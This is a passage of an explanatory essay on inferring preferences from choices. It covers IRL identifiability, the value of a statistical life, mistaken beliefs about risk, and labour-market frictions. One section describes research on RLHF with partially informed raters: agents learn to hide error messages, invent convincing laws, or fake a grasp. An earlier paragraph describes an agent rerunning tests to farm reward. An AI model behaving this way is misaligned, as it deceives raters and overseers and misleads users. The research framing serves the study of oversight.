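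The analyst can also restrict the form of the reward. If the analyst assumes one running cost for old engines and one price for all replacements, the two observed probabilities determine the two unknowns, and the solution is reward A. The assumed form excludes reward B, although the data do not contradict it.

An exclusion restriction assumes that some recorded fact affects the future but not the current reward. Suppose half the old engines will get free repairs starting next year. If the manager replaces those engines less often, the difference must come from the value of the future, since this month's costs are the same. Rawat and Rust note that restrictions on rewards can also identify β, though analysts more often assume its value.

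The remaining option is to watch the same person in a different environment. Each environment leaves its own h undetermined, but the reward must be the same in both. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments determine the reward up to a constant if their transitions or discount factors differ enough that no shaping term, apart from a constant, could be added to the reward without changing the choices in at least one of them. The garage before and after durable engines meets this condition, so records from both periods would determine the reward up to a constant.

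Cao and colleagues warn that when two environments differ only slightly, as they may in practice, small errors in the estimated probabilities can become large errors in the reward. The method also assumes that the person's values stay the same between environments or, if the analyst compares two people, that both want the same things.

### Forecasts that survive without a unique reward

An analyst who cannot identify the reward may still be able to answer the question at hand. Suppose the bus company wants to compare replacing every engine as soon as it is old with never replacing any. If we start from a new engine and leave out the manager's hidden reasons, these plans are worth −31.7 and −27 under reward A, and −4.7 and 0 under reward B. Never replacing is better by 4.7 points under both rewards.

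This follows from the cancellation, because shaping changes the value of every plan by the same amount. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that choices identify all such differences between plans, as long as the transitions and the discount factor stay the same. In that case, the log-probability reward is good enough to compare plans. It is also safe to predict behaviour after an option is removed. If the company forbade replacing new engines, rewards A and B would both predict that the manager replaces old ones in about 23% of months. But predictions for new transitions generally depend on which reward is right.

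*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) develops a general way to check whether the data identify a given forecast, whether the forecast concerns a change to payoffs or to the options. It applies the check to firms entering and leaving a market and to farmers' use of land, and finds in both cases that the data identify only some forecasts. When the data don't identify a single answer, they may still limit it to a range. *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues) calculates the narrowest bounds that the data and assumptions allow. For the durable engines, a correct range would have to include both 12% and 90%.

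### Using these remedies in reward learning

Preference learning from single answers largely avoids the problem. The comparisons leave only a constant for each prompt undetermined, which doesn't affect which answer the chatbot should give. The problem returns when developers train agents that work in many steps and raters judge the steps one at a time. A rater may approve of a coding agent running its tests because doing so catches bugs later. If the reward model gives points just for running tests, an agent could collect points by running the same tests again and again.

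The problem applies fully to IRL, since its users want rewards that work in new environments. But machine learning has an advantage over economics, because a robotics laboratory can ask someone to demonstrate the same task in several rooms, whereas the economists who studied Danish car taxes had to rely on a tax that rarely changed. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an algorithm for choosing the environments. If the learner can pick any environment, the number of environments it needs grows only with the logarithm of d ÷ ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the acceptable error. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the approach to several experts. According to Rawat and Rust, its results guarantee that a reward will transfer if the environments' transitions are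 different enough, even when the reward is not fully identified.

Anchors, meaning actions whose reward is known in advance, are harder to find. A reader can quit a story, but a driver halfway across a bridge has no such option. A blank reply doesn't give a chatbot a fixed zero, because it is a worse failure when someone asks about a drug overdose than when someone tells a joke.

Researchers use neural networks because nobody knows the right formula for the reward, so restricting its form conflicts with the reason for using them. The Google Maps model, which adjusts the reward for every stretch of road, did little to rule out rival explanations of people's routes.

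Adversarial IRL, which Justin Fu and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses an exclusion restriction instead. It assumes that the reward depends only on the state, and it learns h alongside the reward. In a simulation that Rawat and Rust describe, Fu's team disabled two legs of a four-legged robot "ant". An imitation method failed completely, but the learned reward let the ant develop a new crawling gait.

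Kang shows that this result requires actions to have predictable outcomes, transitions to link the states closely enough, and training to reach its exact optimum. If any of these conditions fails, or if the reward depends on the action, the ambiguity can return. Robots that only need to reach a place may come close to meeting the conditions, but economic choices seldom do, because most actions have drawbacks of their own that affect the reward.

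### Separating values from irrationality

So far we have assumed that the analyst knows how the manager turns rewards into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour p(R).

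Any reward is then compatible with any behaviour. For any reward R the observer proposes, some planner would produce exactly what the person did, even if it is only one that ignores R and always acts that way. Watching the person in more environments may not help, since a strange enough planner can account for the new behaviour as well. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a machine does on the person's behalf, there is a possible reward under which its loss is at least half the worst loss possible.

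Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when many theories fit the same data, doesn't identify the right planner and reward. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the two together. Any pair that fits has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour, but several absurd pairs are almost that simple. In one, the manager wants nothing and acts from fixed habit. In another, the manager wants, at each moment, exactly the action taken. In a third, the manager wants to avoid each of those actions and always chooses the worst one available. A sensible account has to say which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes it longer.

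Reversing a sensible account of someone's choices also adds almost nothing to its length. Someone who wants R and plans well behaves exactly like someone who wants −R and plans equally badly. Likewise, changing the sign of every reward and of σ in the logit rule leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Economists and machine learning researchers rule out the reversed version by assuming that σ is positive, meaning that people tend to choose what they value. That assumption is very reasonable, but it doesn't come from the choice data.

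Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge a technical weak point in their argument. A program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible account is the shortest. They reply that the result should hold in any reasonable language, although nobody has settled what counts as reasonable.

Another response is to say more about the planner. Some researchers treat biases as the best use of limited mental effort, which would make much apparent irrationality rational. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this is extremely hard to do in practice and assumes people want roughly what evolution selected for. Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Rohin Shah and colleagues learned the planner and the reward in separate steps and ran into serious practical difficulties.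 They add that the impossibility result concerns learning both at once from a single stream of data, with a preference for the simplest combination of the two.

These replies limit the result but do not refute it, since each adds an assumption or a kind of data that Armstrong and Mindermann left out. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such assumptions are available. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that they share assumptions about what others want. The reversed manager poses little practical danger, because nobody would believe in one. Cases with two believable explanations are harder. For example, a worker who takes a risky job may care little about the risk or may have failed to think about it, and the choice looks the same either way.

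### How wrong the choice model can be

Every assumed planner will be somewhat wrong, so it matters which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact test. Suppose the analyst assumes that people turn rewards into behaviour by rule f, but they actually follow rule g. With unlimited data, the analyst finds a reward under which f produces the observed behaviour. Skalse and Abate call f robust to g if that reward is always equivalent to the true one.

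Their strict standard treats two rewards as equivalent if both rank all possible plans in the same order. They prove that this happens exactly when the rewards differ only by shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and changes that keep each action's average reward the same. A looser standard requires only that the same plans come out best. Under either standard, f is robust to g only if people behave as f would predict for some reward equivalent to their true one.

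For the logit rule, a wrong σ is therefore harmless, because it only rescales the inferred rewards and leaves the ranking of plans unchanged. By the strict standard, the analyst cannot safely get anything else about the rule wrong.

The looser standard allows much wider departures from the logit rule in Bayesian IRL, which combines that rule with the ordinary Bellman equation. People can choose in almost any way, provided that they sometimes take every action and take the best one most often. The plans that are best under the inferred reward will then be the ones that are actually best in that environment. The inferred reward may still misstate how much better those plans are than others, so it would be no use to a regulator who needs a rate of exchange between money and risk.

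A wrong discount factor is more serious, because the shaping terms that cancel at one value of β don't cancel at another. Suppose the manager replaces old engines to save on later repairs, but the analyst assumes the manager ignores the future. The analyst will conclude the manager enjoys replacing old engines. A machine that plans ahead with that reward would have a reason to wear engines out faster.

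Both standards require exact equivalence, so failing them does not show how large the error will be. In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate also measure the distance between the inferred reward and the true one. They cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong assumptions about how people choose led to large errors in the inferred reward. The errors shrank as the assumptions became more accurate.

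## Mistaken beliefs about risk

The estimates so far have relied on rational expectations, the assumption that people know the odds. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. When it is false, an analyst who still relies on it will mistake some of people's errors about the odds for preferences.

### How misperception biases a wage study

Let p be the true risk of death in a job and q the risk that workers perceive, both in deaths per 100,000 a year. Suppose that

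q = a + bp.

Workers can only ask for extra pay for danger they perceive. If they want v dollars for each unit of perceived risk, wages are

w = w₀ + vq = (w₀ + va) + vb × p.

An economist who regresses wages on true risk will find a slope of vb, when the workers' actual rate is v. Suppose v is $80 per 1 in 100,000 of added risk, so the true VSL is $8 million, and b is 0.5. If two jobs' risks differ by 1 in 100,000, workers perceive only half the difference, so the more dangerous job pays $40 more and the economist reports a VSL of $4 million. If b were 2, the estimate would be $16 million.

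The constant a does not affect the estimate. If workers add 3 in 100,000 to the risk of every job, the gaps in risk between jobs stay the same, and so do the gaps in pay. The logit model also depends only on differences between options, so a cancels and b multiplies the weight on risk.

But *a* has to be the same for every job. Suppose a safe job has a risk of 1 and a dangerous one a risk of 5, and workers add 2 only to the dangerous job's risk, perhaps because its accidents make the news. They think the gap is 6 when it is really 4, so they want $480 extra to take the dangerous job, and the estimate rises to $12 million.

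Workers' errors about risk average out if they are unrelated to which jobs the workers take. They may well be related, though, because a worker who underestimates a danger is more likely to accept the job. People who underestimate the risk will then be overrepresented in dangerous jobs, even if the population as a whole estimates it about right.

### What people believe about causes of death

The best-known evidence of mistaken beliefs about risk comes from *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), in which Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to estimate how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. For reference, they told some people the true toll from car accidents, about 50,000, and others the toll from electrocution, about 1,000. People overestimated rare causes such as botulism and tornadoes and underestimated common ones such as stroke and diabetes.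 They also judged that accidents killed about as many people as disease, although disease killed roughly 15 times as many.

The judgements formed a curve, so the bias in wage studies' estimates of the VSL depends on how steep the curve is at the risks workers actually face. The judgements therefore don't establish that b is low, or that wage studies understate the VSL. For example, if perceived risk is q = 4√p, the slope of the curve is 2 ÷ √p.

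| True risk per 100,000 | Perceived risk | Slope (b) | Estimate if the true VSL is $8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | $16 million |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | $8 million |
| 16 | 16 | 0.5 | $4 million |

The wage study's estimate is correct in the case where workers with a true risk of 4 think their jobs are twice as dangerous as they are, and off by half in the case where workers with a true risk of 16 know their risk exactly. So a survey that finds workers well informed about their own job doesn't show whether the VSL is biased. The economist needs to know how much more dangerous they think the next job is.

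Comparing people's estimates with national death tolls is also a poor test of how well they know the risks in their own lives. Daniel Benjamin and William Dougan argued in 1997 that much of the apparent bias disappears when people's estimates are compared with death rates in their own age group. People also have more reason to learn about the risks they face, as a roofer does with falls, than about risks like botulism.

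In *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* (1984), Kip Viscusi and Charles O'Connor surveyed 335 workers in the chemical industry about the danger of their jobs. Each worker marked that danger on a line that also showed the average injury rate for American industry, then read a warning label for a chemical that would supposedly replace the ones they handled. Workers who read the label for sodium bicarbonate (baking soda) lowered their estimate of the danger. Those who read labels for asbestos or TNT raised theirs sharply and said they would want thousands of dollars more a year. This supports the step in the derivation where pay follows perceived risk, but the survey doesn't measure b, and the wage demands were answers to a hypothetical question.

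### Asking, choosing the setting, and informing

The most direct correction is to ask people what they believe. In *Measuring Expectations* (2004), Charles Manski argued that economists should collect people's beliefs as probabilities instead of assuming them, because many combinations of beliefs and preferences can explain the same choice. People are willing to give such probabilities, and their answers are mostly sensible. However, the answers cluster on round numbers, and people often say 50% when they have no idea.

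Rounding matters a great deal here because someone who answers in whole percentages cannot express a risk of 1 in 100,000. Viscusi and O'Connor's marked line is one way to avoid this problem. Starting points also affect answers. In the 1978 study, people who had heard the car figure gave higher estimates than those who had heard the electrocution figure. If a question's wording doubles every answer, it also doubles the measured b, which halves the corrected VSL.

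It is safer to estimate v from two regressions on true risk than from one regression of wages on stated beliefs. Careless answers add noise to q, and noise in an explanatory variable pulls its slope towards zero. If the noise varies as much as the beliefs do, the estimated slope is half the true one. Regressing wages on true risk gives vb, regressing stated beliefs on true risk gives b, and dividing the first by the second gives v. In the example, that is $40 ÷ 0.5 = $80. Noise that is unrelated to true risk does not bias this ratio, but an error in the scale of the answers does.

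Another approach is to find a place where people already know the risks. León and Miguel chose the estuary in Sierra Leone partly for this reason. Newspapers reported the accidents, the British High Commission warned that no route was free of risk, and people regularly discussed the best way to cross. Travellers had a fairly good idea of which craft were riskier, and they were especially aware of the danger of the helicopter. But the VSL depends on the size of the gaps between the risks, not just their order. If travellers rank all four craft correctly but think the gaps are twice their true size, the estimated VSL will still be double the true one. *The Heterogeneous Value of a Statistical Life* (Greenberg, Greenstone and colleagues, 2021) similarly argues that American soldiers deciding whether to reenlist had a good idea of the risks, since most had already served in a combat zone.

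Such places and the people in them are unusual. Information experiments can be used more widely because the researcher supplies the knowledge. In a study published in 2007, Malgosia Madajewicz and colleagues tested household wells in Bangladesh for arsenic and told each family the result. Before the test, an economist who assumed the families' beliefs were correct would have seen them drink contaminated water with other wells in reach and concluded that they hardly cared about poison. Learning that their well was unsafe made families 37 percentage points more likely to change wells within a year. Those who changed spent about fifteen times as long fetching water as before.

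The families knew what they would gain by spending the extra time, so that time indicates how much they valued the gain. An experiment like this can still mislead if the message influences families in ways besides informing them. For example, a family may change wells because a visitor with a testing kit clearly expects it to.

### Should policy follow perceived or actual risk?

Paul Portney's parable *Trouble in Happyville* (1992) describes a town where all 1,000 adults believe that a natural substance in their water may cause cancer. Each would pay $1,000 toward equipment to remove it. The world's best risk assessors are sure that the substance is harmless. The director of environmental protection has explained this repeatedly, but nobody has changed their mind. Portney asks whether the town should buy the equipment.

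The case for buying the equipment is that the money belongs to the residents, who have heard the evidence and want to spend it this way. Their worry also harms them, and they will spend money on bottled water if the director refuses. But the equipment will save nobody, and spending the same million dollars on a dangerous junction might save someone. The residents want the equipment only because they mistakenly think it will protect them from cancer.

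Regulators who count expected deaths would agree with the risk assessors here that preventing no deaths brings no benefit. But they multiply expected deaths by a VSL that comes mostly from wage studies, which reflect workers' perceptions of risk. Suppose b is 0.5 and a rule costing $60 million would prevent ten deaths. At the reported VSL of $4 million, the benefit is $40 million and the rule fails a cost-benefit test. At the $8 million that workers would pay if they knew the odds, the benefit is $80 million and it passes. The uncorrected figure is a good forecast of what people would actually pay for the rule, provided they underrate its effect as much as they underrate differences between jobs.

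The usual method therefore uses facts to count deaths and perceptions to value preventing one. This mix is hard to defend, because respecting perceptions would mean paying for Happyville's equipment, and following the facts would mean correcting the VSL for b. People care about a risk mainly because they care about the harm, so following the facts is the better general rule, as long as the regulator separately counts worry and spending on bottled water.

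### How an error turns into a reward

The Google Maps model gave the gated road in Nottingham a false bonus because of an error in the map that the drivers didn't share. Drivers can also be the ones who are mistaken. A driver who wrongly thinks a bridge is closed will take the long way round, and an IRL model that assumes she knows the roads will infer that she dislikes the bridge.

In the dynamic model, choices reveal Q, which combines the immediate reward with the value the person expects to follow. If the analyst works out the expected future with the true odds when the person had different ones in mind, the difference ends up in the reward. Apart from the shaping terms in the previous section,

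inferred reward = true reward + β × (expected future value under the person's beliefs − expected future value under the true odds).

Suppose the garage manager thinks an old engine has a 10% chance of failing on the road next month, when the true chance is 2%, and a failure reduces the reward by 20 points. With β = 0.9, the analyst's estimate of the reward for waiting is too low by 0.9 × 0.08 × 20 = 1.44 points, which makes the manager seem to dislike old engines apart from their risk of failure.

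Better information will not fix the inferred reward. A manager who learned that the risk was 2% would start keeping engines longer. A machine trained on the inferred reward would still subtract 1.44 points every month for a dislike the manager never had, even if it had the correct risk figure.

Letting beliefs vary makes the identification problem harder. In the two-state garage, the choices already leave four rewards undetermined, and beliefs about what follows each action in each state add four more unknowns. Rawat and Rust point out that the newer "model-free" methods of IRL have the same problem. Those methods learn directly from records of what happened next, without estimating the odds, so they implicitly assume that people's expectations matched the recorded outcomes.

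### Two explanations of tennis serves

An analyst who knows the reward can use the same equations to recover beliefs. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) does this for professional players, on the reasonable assumption that a server wants to win. The server aims each serve to the receiver's left, right or body and gets a second attempt if the first misses. To win the service game, the server needs at least four points and a lead of two.

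Using volunteers' records of professional matches, Anderson and colleagues estimate how often each kind of serve lands in and wins the point, given the score and the directions of recent serves. They then look for the odds a player would have to believe for his serves to be close to the best choices, and find that these differ from the measured odds. If Rafael Nadal chose the best serves under the measured odds, his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic would rise from 71% to 91.5%. Djokovic's chance against Nadal would rise from 83% to 93.7%. Small advantages add up over a game, so a player who wins 55% of points wins 62.3% of games.

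Anderson and colleagues attribute most of the loss to wrong beliefs and less of it to an inability to work out the best serve. The model that most often fits best assumes that players try to win the current point. In that model, Andy Murray's beliefs imply that he wins 72% of his service games against Djokovic, which is his actual rate. But he thinks the three serve directions are more alike than they are. In the wage formula's terms, he has the level right and b too low. A model in which players plan for the whole game implies much more pessimistic beliefs, with Murray expecting to win only 58%, and the data reject it for nearly every pair.

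The predicted gains are probably too large. Anderson and colleagues warn that receivers would notice a new pattern and adapt to it. They also check their results against 500 random variations in the odds, but these are centred on the same estimates they used to build the strategy, so the check won't fully correct for lucky estimates. The inferred beliefs are less certain than the gains, because something else might explain why a player mixes his serves. A player who knows that one direction is better today, but varies his serve so that opponents can't learn his habits, would appear to believe that all directions are about equal.

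Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, uses the same match records and makes the opposite assumption. The question there is how much risk players take on the serve. A safer serve lands in more often, but it wins fewer points outright and leads to more rallies. Dupuy assumes that players choose perfectly and know their odds, so if they serve too safely to maximise their chance of winning, they must enjoy winning rallies. The model gives each player a score of

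chance of winning the point + (β − 1) × chance of winning it in a rally,

where β is now the value of a point won in a rally, compared with 1 for a point won by the serve alone. Of 151 players, 119 come out with β above 1, and for 76 of them the difference is statistically significant. Without this taste, the average player would win 0.4 percentage points more of the points on his serve. That adds up to 2.4 points on the chance of winning a match and about $33,000 in expected prize money at the 2025 US Open.

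A player who underestimates the benefit of a bolder second serve would also serve too safely, and in Dupuy's model he would appear to love rallies. Dupuy cites evidence from outside the model that players do enjoy rallies. They say they want to enjoy themselves, and they spend about 90% of their practice on rallies, although servers win about 45% of their points on unreturned serves. But players who underrate the serve would also neglect it in practice. The two studies examine different decisions, so both could be right. In each, though, an assumption determines whether the lost points are attributed to a mistake or to enjoyment. An experiment could test this by showing players the measured odds. Those who were mistaken should change their serves, while those who love rallies should serve as before.

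### Inferring beliefs and rewards together

People separate beliefs from desires every day, often from a single episode. Chris Baker and colleagues, whose 2017 work Rawat and Rust cite, built a model of how people do this. In one of their scenarios, a hungry student walks past a Korean food truck to look round a corner, sees a Lebanese truck parked there, turns back and buys Korean food. Most observers infer that the student had hoped to find a Mexican truck there instead. The purchase alone would suggest that Korean was the favourite, but the walk makes sense only if the student was unsure which truck was round the corner and wanted something better than Korean food.

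Owain Evans and colleagues brought this approach to reward learning in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016). Their program calculates how a person would act under many combinations of preferences and beliefs, and gives more weight to the combinations that fit the person's observed choices. In small simulated towns with a few restaurants, it could infer that someone who walked to a closed restaurant may not have known it was closed. Its conclusions were broadly similar to those of people who judged the same stories. But the researchers had to list the possible beliefs in advance, which is manageable for opening hours but much harder for everything a person might get wrong about a legal letter.

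Siddharth Reddy and colleagues used an approach closer to the tennis study's in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018). They first watched people on tasks with a known goal and inferred how each person thought the controls worked. In a spacecraft-landing game, their software then inferred what a player was trying to make the craft do and sent the commands that would do it, which helped people land. In simulations, they also used the inferred beliefs to learn unknown rewards more accurately. This works if people carry the same misunderstanding from the known tasks to the unknown ones. Players probably do so with a mistaken idea of how thrusters work, but a worker who is wrong about one chemical may not be wrong in the same way about the next.

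### Raters who see only part of the work

Raters have the same problem when they judge AI systems whose work they can't fully see or check. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what RLHF learns from such raters. The paper keeps the logit rule but applies it to the value a rater expects, given what she believes happened.

Take the rater who prefers the letter to the landlord that cites an invented tenancy law. Suppose a letter with no law is worth 0 to her, a real law adds 2 points, and an invented one costs 3. If she is 90% sure that the law is real, she gives the letter an expected value of

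0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−3) = 1.5.

Ordinary RLHF assumes that she saw what she was judging, so it learns that this letter is worth 1.5, though its true value to her is −3. Suppose another letter cites a real but obscure law, and she thinks there is only a 30% chance that the law is real. Given that belief, the letter's expected value is −1.5, though its true value to her is 2.

Training on such scores pushes a chatbot in two directions. It can produce more of what raters overrate, such as convincing inventions, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. Or it can do the task less well because it puts effort into correcting raters' doubts, such as by filling the letter with proof that the obscure law exists, which they call overjustification. They prove that if what raters see is fully determined by what happened, a system that is best by the raters' judgement but not in fact must do at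 least one of the two. The comparison is with a truly best system that the raters would score lower.

If developers knew the rater's beliefs, they could work backwards. Call the values of a real and an invented law x and y. The two letters give

0.9x + 0.1y = 1.5 and 0.3x + 0.7y = −1.5,

and the only solution is x = 2 and y = −3. But suppose she is 90% sure of every law she sees. Then there is only the first equation, and x = 1 with y = 6 fits just as well. A chatbot trained on that solution would have every reason to invent laws. Lang and colleagues call what remains undetermined the ambiguity, and unlike reward shaping it can change which behaviour is best.

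They also prove that if there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs lead to small errors in the inferred values. The size of the errors in the values depends on how much the rater's beliefs differ from each other. If the rater is 90% sure that one law is real and 80% sure that another is, the expected values are 1.5 and 1.0. Developers who record the 80% as 85% will infer that an invented law loses 7.5 points when it actually loses 3.

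Lang and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated agent that installs software while a simulated rater reads the log. The agent can hide error messages or produce long logs that the rater dislikes. In four set-ups, ordinary RLHF never learned the best action. A version given the rater's beliefs learned it in three, though in one of these the feedback did not determine which action was best, and Lang and colleagues attributed the success to luck. In the fourth, it still learned to hide errors.

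Nobody can write down a rater's beliefs about every line of a long log, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes beliefs in terms of a few features that matter to the rater. In a well-known early case, raters watching a video rewarded a simulated robot hand because they thought it had grasped a ball, when the hand was only in front of the ball. Developers who knew about the illusion could attribute the reward to grasping, which is what the raters wanted. Lang and Forré prove that feedback determines the raters' values when their beliefs, across everything they see, vary enough to cover the possible combinations of features.

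Developers can work without the rater's exact list of features if they have a richer description that can be translated into it. Lang and Forré suggest taking this description from the internal representations of a large AI model. The proposal is theoretical, without experiments, and would need evidence that the model represents raters' mistaken beliefs as well as the truth.

### Asking raters what they believe

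It would be simpler to ask raters what they believe. Next to "Which letter is better?", developers could add "How likely is it that this law exists?" For narrow questions like this one, belief elicitation should carry over well, and in some ways it should work better than it does for economists. Raters can express 90% or 30% much more easily than 1 in 100,000. Developers can look up the law and measure how accurate raters' beliefs are. They can also run an information experiment whenever they like, by showing half the raters the search result and comparing the two groups' verdicts.

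Asking people about their beliefs carries over much less well to reward learning when the rater does not know which risks to consider. Travellers in Freetown knew that boats could sink, but a rater reading a clean log may never have heard that an agent can suppress error messages. Asking the rater about this possibility would change the belief that the developers wanted to measure. Long tasks also contain too many such possibilities to ask about one by one.

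Beliefs can also go out of date. Lang and colleagues note that a perfectly rational rater who knew exactly how the system behaves would make no errors on average, even without seeing the work. So telling raters how often a chatbot's citations have turned out to be false should help. But training changes the chatbot, and it favours whatever the raters still overrate. By contrast, surveying workers' beliefs about a factory doesn't make it more dangerous in the places they overlooked. Developers who train on corrected verdicts would have to keep measuring raters' beliefs about the system's newest outputs.

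Where checking is practical, it is better than modelling a rater's ignorance. Lang and colleagues mention combining a few judgements based on full information, which take more effort to collect, with many easier ones based on partial information. The fully informed judgements would also reveal where the raters' beliefs are wrong. They also suggest letting raters question the AI system about what it did, but that helps only if its answers are true.

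## Choices made from a limited set of options

A worker can know the risks of a job exactly and still have little choice about taking it. Suppose she gets one offer, a $38,000 job with a 5 in 100,000 risk of death each year, and would otherwise have $20,000 to live on. If nothing else about the job matters to her, accepting it shows only that avoiding the risk is worth less to her than the $18,000 she gains. Her VSL is therefore below

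$18,000 ÷ 0.00005 = $360 million.

That is true of almost everyone, so an economist learns almost nothing from her choice. But if the economist wrongly assumes that she turned down a risk-free job at $37,900, she seems to have accepted the whole risk for an extra $100, and the economist concludes that her VSL is at most $2 million.

The two conclusions differ because they rest on different assumptions about a person's choice set, meaning the options she knew about and could have chosen. Wage data record the job a worker took but rarely the offers she turned down. Hedonic wage studies fill this gap by assuming a competitive market, in which she could have had any job open to people with her skills.

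### Why dangerous jobs can also pay badly

Most workers hear of a suitable opening only now and then. Economists use the term "search frictions" for the time, cost and luck involved in finding a job. Because of these frictions, one employer can offer a worse deal than another and still fill its posts.

Suppose every worker wants $80 for each 1 in 100,000 of added risk, which is a VSL of $8 million.

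| Job | Risk per 100,000 | Wage in a competitive market | Wage with frictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | $40,080 | $40,480 |
| Dangerous | 5 | $40,400 | $40,400 |

In the competitive market, both jobs are worth $40,000 to a worker after subtracting $80 for each unit of risk. With frictions, the safe employer offers a job worth $400 more, and the dangerous employer can still hire workers who haven't heard of a better offer. The dangerous job now pays $80 less than the safe one, so a wage regression gives a VSL of minus $2 million, even though workers dislike danger as much as before.

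This pattern is realistic because an employer who wants to offer a better job often improves both pay and conditions. Mas (2025), in *Non-Wage Amenities*, reviews evidence that jobs with better conditions also tend to pay more, and concludes that wage regressions have generally failed to give reliable estimates of what workers want. Sullivan and To (2013), in *Job Dispersion and Compensating Wage Differentials*, trace the failure to differences in the total value of jobs, which they call job dispersion.

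Employers also have more power over pay when workers have few other jobs to choose from. In May 2020, Covid-19 had made many jobs more dangerous, but few firms were hiring. The economist Arindrajit Dube told WRVO Public Media (2020) that pay normally rises with danger because employers compete for workers, and that this "really breaks down" when hardly anyone is hiring. In one poll from the pandemic, fewer than half of workers had received a raise, and the average raise was just over a dollar an hour. These figures cover only a few months, though, and wages may take longer to adjust.

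Savings let a worker wait for a better offer. In the same poll, more than 40% of those who could not pay all their bills if they took time off said they would probably keep going to work with a fever. Kniesner and Viscusi (2022), in *Compensating Differentials for Occupational Health and Safety Risks*, report that workers with more assets choose safer jobs. They attribute this to people wanting more safety as they get richer, but workers with savings can also afford to turn down a dangerous job.

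### Strong tastes and small wage gaps

Bonhomme and Jolivet (2009), in *The pervasive absence of compensating differentials*, measured tastes and wage gaps separately. Their data followed workers in eight European countries and covered five job features besides pay, including the type of work and job security. In their model of job search, some workers move because they find a better job, while others have to move whether or not the new job is better. Only the voluntary moves are good evidence of what workers want. Someone who chooses to give up pay for a secure job probably values security.

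Bonhomme and Jolivet found that workers strongly value these features, especially job security, but that jobs without them did not pay significantly more. A worker's tastes affect which offers she accepts, but an employer has to pay extra for bad conditions only if enough of its workers could get something better. When Bonhomme and Jolivet simulated markets with fewer frictions, pay began to compensate for bad conditions only when the frictions were extremely low.

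Later studies that model job search found that working conditions do affect pay considerably. Sorkin's *Ranking Firms Using Revealed Preference* estimates how much workers value firms from their moves between them, without using pay. About 40% of direct moves between American employers are to lower-paying firms, so workers must care about more than pay. Sorkin concludes that earnings vary more than they would if all jobs were equally pleasant. Lamadon, Lise and colleagues (2025) attribute half of the variation in what the same worker could earn at different firms to aspects of the jobs other than pay. These results concern working conditions in general and don't give a price for the risk of death.

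### Does hazard pay exist?

Economists disagree about whether dangerous jobs pay extra. Dorman and Boden (2021), in the Economic Policy Institute's *Risk without reward*, argue that hazard pay is largely a myth. They point to nursing assistants, whose injury rate is more than twice the average and whose median pay is barely above the poverty level for a family of four.

A raw comparison like this can't settle the question, because nursing assistants also differ from better-paid workers in training. But in a 2021 post about *Risk without reward*, the statistician Andrew Gelman points out that a simple regression of pay on risk has a strongly negative slope. Economists get a positive slope only after adding other variables, so the result depends on which ones they add.

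Wage studies usually control for workers' traits, such as education and age. Dorman and Boden object that employers differ too. If firms with expensive machinery or few competitors pay everyone more and are also more dangerous, the extra pay will look like hazard pay in a wage study. In *Wage Compensation for Dangerous Work Revisited*, Dorman and Hagstrom (1998) added industry-level variables to American data from 1982, which changed the estimates dramatically. They found signs that nonunion workers in dangerous jobs earned less than similar workers in safer ones.

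There is also a bias in the other direction. More productive workers tend to get jobs that are both safer and better paid, so if the data don't fully capture productivity, hazard pay will look too small. Dorman says in Gelman's post that every economist who reviewed the 2021 report thought this was the main problem.

The estimates also differ between groups of workers. In a 2020 study by Viscusi and Nick Marquiss, each extra unit of fatal risk was associated with 0.29% more pay for workers born in the United States, but 0.48% less for Mexican immigrants in the 2015 data. Dorman and Boden's explanation is that immigrants have less power to demand compensation. This is much more plausible than reading the second figure as a preference, which would mean that Mexican immigrants enjoy danger. Dorman and Boden are cautious about the pattern, though, because they distrust the method that produced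 it.

Kniesner and Viscusi reply that much of the criticism applies to older studies that used crude risk data. Since 2004, most American studies have used a full census of fatal injuries at work, usually broken down by industry and occupation. The breakdown matters because risk varies widely within an industry. Mining as a whole had about 15 deaths per 100,000 workers in 2019, while clerical workers in mining have had a rate of about 0.5. The median estimate from studies using the census is $11.1 million, and half of the estimates fall between $7.2 million and $16.8 million. Some studies also follow the same workers from job to job, which controls for fixed differences in ability.

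Following workers doesn't solve the problem of limited options. A worker who leaves a dangerous, badly paid job for a safe, well-paid one has found a better job, but these studies assume that the two jobs were equally attractive. Evidence from outside the labour market helps more, because car buyers usually have many models to choose from. A 2015 study of airbags and car prices estimated a VSL of $10.5 million, close to the wage estimates. A study of state speed limits estimated only $1.54 million in 1997 dollars, although states, not drivers, set those limits.

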